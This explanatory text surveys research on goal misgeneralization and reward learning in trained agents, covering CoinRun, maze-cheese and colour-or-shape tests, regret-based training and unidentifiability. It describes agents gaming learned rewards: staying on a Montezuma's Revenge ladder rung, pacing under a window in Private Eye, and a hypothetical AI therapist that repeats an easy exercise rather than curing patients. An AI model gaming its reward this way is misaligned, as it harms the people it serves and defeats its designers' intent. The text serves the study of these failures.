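Counting the coins an agent collects is a poor way to tell whether it is pursuing them, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often a policy would touch an invisible coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder comparison in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it on 55.50%.

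With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be due to chance, but it may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. On one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was visible behind it.

#### How a maze agent divides its choices

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random places within a larger region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agents found cheese elsewhere, but location still influenced their behavior unless the region was quite large.

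In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent from this series that had trained with cheese in the top right five-by-five region. They tested it in mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Over 5,239 such mazes with the cheese outside that region, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

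The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. A statistical model using these three distances predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent that maximizes discounted return, which depends only on the number of steps. It seemed to matter even after accounting for steps, although Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of steps. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

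An agent that goes to the corner might have failed to detect the cheese. The team found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, whose activations track the cheese's location. Replacing these activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze. The network therefore detects the cheese and uses its location, but the agent sometimes goes to the corner anyway.

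#### Color or shape

The agent in a third test had trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials (95% confidence interval roughly 83% to 95%).

The researchers excluded mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They don't mention excluding mazes where it had to pass through the gem to reach the line, and including those could have raised the gem's share. Because the placement was random, a preference for one side is unlikely to explain the result.

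#### Checking that the agent is pursuing anything

A low reward in a new environment can also mean that the agent has lost its skills. Langosco and colleagues tell these cases apart with a method by Orseau and colleagues called agents and devices. The method calculates how likely the agent's path would be for a goal-seeker, averaged over all the squares that could be the goal. It also calculates how likely the path would be for a device, a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly ahead, averaged over all such rules.

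Langosco and colleagues tested the method on four types of scripted path in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The scores are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a more likely path:

| Scripted path | Score as goal-seeker | Score as device | Probability of goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
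| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the goal's old position, the difference of 15.9 makes a goal-seeker about 8 million times as likely as a device. The method classifies all four paths correctly, but the paths came from a script, not from the trained agents. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments, sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

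### Putting the missing choices into training

Training can't rule out rival goals if no level makes the agent choose between them. Langosco and colleagues introduced this choice in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in some training levels. When they did this in just 2% of levels, the agent ran to the end without the coin far less often, and doing it in more levels reduced these failures further.

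In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share of levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner on 99% of levels and elsewhere on 1%. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so it may stop at this one. They prove that if the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, training can accept a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal.

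Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. This is the same quantity as the competence shortfall of 6.4 in room D. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret on most levels and a lot on the few where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on those next. They prove that a policy that keeps its worst-case regret close to the minimum can't fall far short of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels.

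Using small gridworlds, they compared this approach with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels:

| Gridworld | Two goals that usually coincide | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese, corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese, dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, collecting keys | about 10% |

With regret-based training, a 1% share of separating levels was enough in the first gridworld. The most advanced version, which also edits levels and calculates the exact best return, worked in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. In practice, engineers usually have to estimate the best return from what the agent has achieved so far. With that estimate, the same method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. When chests are rare, a high return is hard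 to achieve by luck, so the estimate understated the importance of the separating levels.

The approach also needs a way to generate the separating levels and a reward that is correct on them. Once an agent has trained on these levels, its behavior there is weak evidence of how it would choose between a new pair of goals, so the engineer needs a new choice test.

### Learning rewards from people's choices

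Engineers also run choice tests on people. In a common method of reward learning, a person picks the better of two short clips of behavior, and a network learns a reward function that predicts these picks. An agent then trains on the learned reward. The problem with Alice's vegetables also arises here, since a person may pick a clip because of what the behavior leads to.

Marklund and colleagues show how this turns value into reward. Suppose both clips start in the same state, and one ends in $s_1$ and the other in $s_1'$. In their model, the person compares the future prospects of the two end states, while the learning method assumes that the person compares their rewards:

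$$P(\text{first clip}) = \sigma\big(V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_1')\big) \quad \text{(how the person chooses)}$$

$$P(\text{first clip}) = \sigma\big(\hat{r}(s_1) - \hat{r}(s_1')\big) \quad \text{(what the method assumes)}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a difference into a probability. With enough clips to link all the states, the best fit sets $\hat{r}$ equal to $V^*$ plus a constant, so the learned reward represents the value of each state.

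In their three-state environment, with the same prize and probability as before, the learned rewards would be 0 for the common state, 16.8 for the instrumental state and 18.9 for the terminal goal. An agent that stays in the instrumental state gets 16.8 per step. One that completes full rounds gets 16.8 + 18.9 = 35.7 every 17 steps, or about 2.1 per step. The agent therefore stays in the instrumental state, just as it does when a designer mixes value into the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with learned rewards this happens whenever the prize exceeds a threshold, which is only about 1.08 in this example.

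This is consistent with the result on shaping, where using the value function as a potential does no harm. Shaping rewards the *change* in value, so the agent can't collect the same reward repeatedly by staying in one place. With the learned reward, the agent is rewarded for the state itself on every visit.

Marklund and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2018 Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching the suspect.

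One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Part of the treatment is to have the patient resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward is high for each short success, the system could get more reward by repeating that first exercise forever than by curing the patient, who would then stop coming.

The assistant can avoid the mistake by using devaluation. To find out whether Alice likes vegetables, it can offer her ice cream that is as healthy as the vegetables. If she now takes the ice cream, she had been choosing the vegetables for her health.

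### Many goals fit the same choices

The main objection to all of these tests is that any record of behavior fits more than one goal. Researchers call this unidentifiability, a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. Langosco and colleagues, following Amin and Singh (2016), describe two kinds.

Representational unidentifiability comes from changes to the reward that never affect behavior. Rewards of 20 for cheese and 10 for crumbs give the same switching point as 10 and 5, so a choice test can measure the ratio between the two rewards but not their absolute size. This does no harm, because both pairs of rewards predict the same choices.

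In the experimental kind, two goals agree in every situation observed so far but would lead to different behavior in some other one. New choices help here. The yellow gem is a good example, since an agent that goes to anything yellow would choose it over the red line, but so would one that avoids red or one that goes to unfamiliar shapes. Two further choices would separate them:

| Goal | Yellow gem or blue line | Red gem or yellow line |
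|---|---|---|
| Go to anything yellow | gem | line |
| Avoid red | either | line |
| Go to unfamiliar shapes | gem | gem |

Only an agent that goes to yellow things would reliably take the gem in the first test and the line in the second. Similarly, the CoinRun wall that the agent could walk through ruled out the goal of reaching the wall. Real agents make mistakes, so a single choice usually makes a goal less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose an agent with one goal would take the gem 95% of the time, an agent with a rival goal would take it 50% of the time, and both goals are equally likely at the start. After five gem choices in a row, the first goal has a probability of 96%.

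Such a figure depends on which goals the engineer included. Déletang and colleagues show this with a room that holds a red pill and a green pill. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and used the two as reference types. When an unknown agent picked up a red pill once, their model gave a 99.6% probability that it was the red-loving type. The model had no third type, such as an agent that takes whichever pill is closer. They acknowledge that meaningful claims about what an unknown agent would have done in other circumstances require a suitable set of reference agents.

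New choices can't rule out every rival explanation of an agent's behavior. Someone can always invent a goal that fits all the results so far but predicts a different choice in a later test, such as "go to cheese until the thousandth test". Scientists face the same problem with any theory, and they usually deal with it by favoring simpler explanations and testing the ones that would matter most if true.

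Designers can also ask people to choose between the remaining goals. Armstrong and colleagues describe a proprietary algorithm that produced two candidate rewards for CoinRun, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at one example image for each and picked the coin. After training on that reward, the agent reached the coin on 71.7% of levels where it had been moved. The algorithm's developers ran this test themselves, on a single game.

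The maze agent may not have a single goal to identify. It goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals depending on the context. For an agent like this, the useful result is the conditions under which it pursues each goal, such as how far the cheese can be from the decision square before the agent usually goes to the corner.
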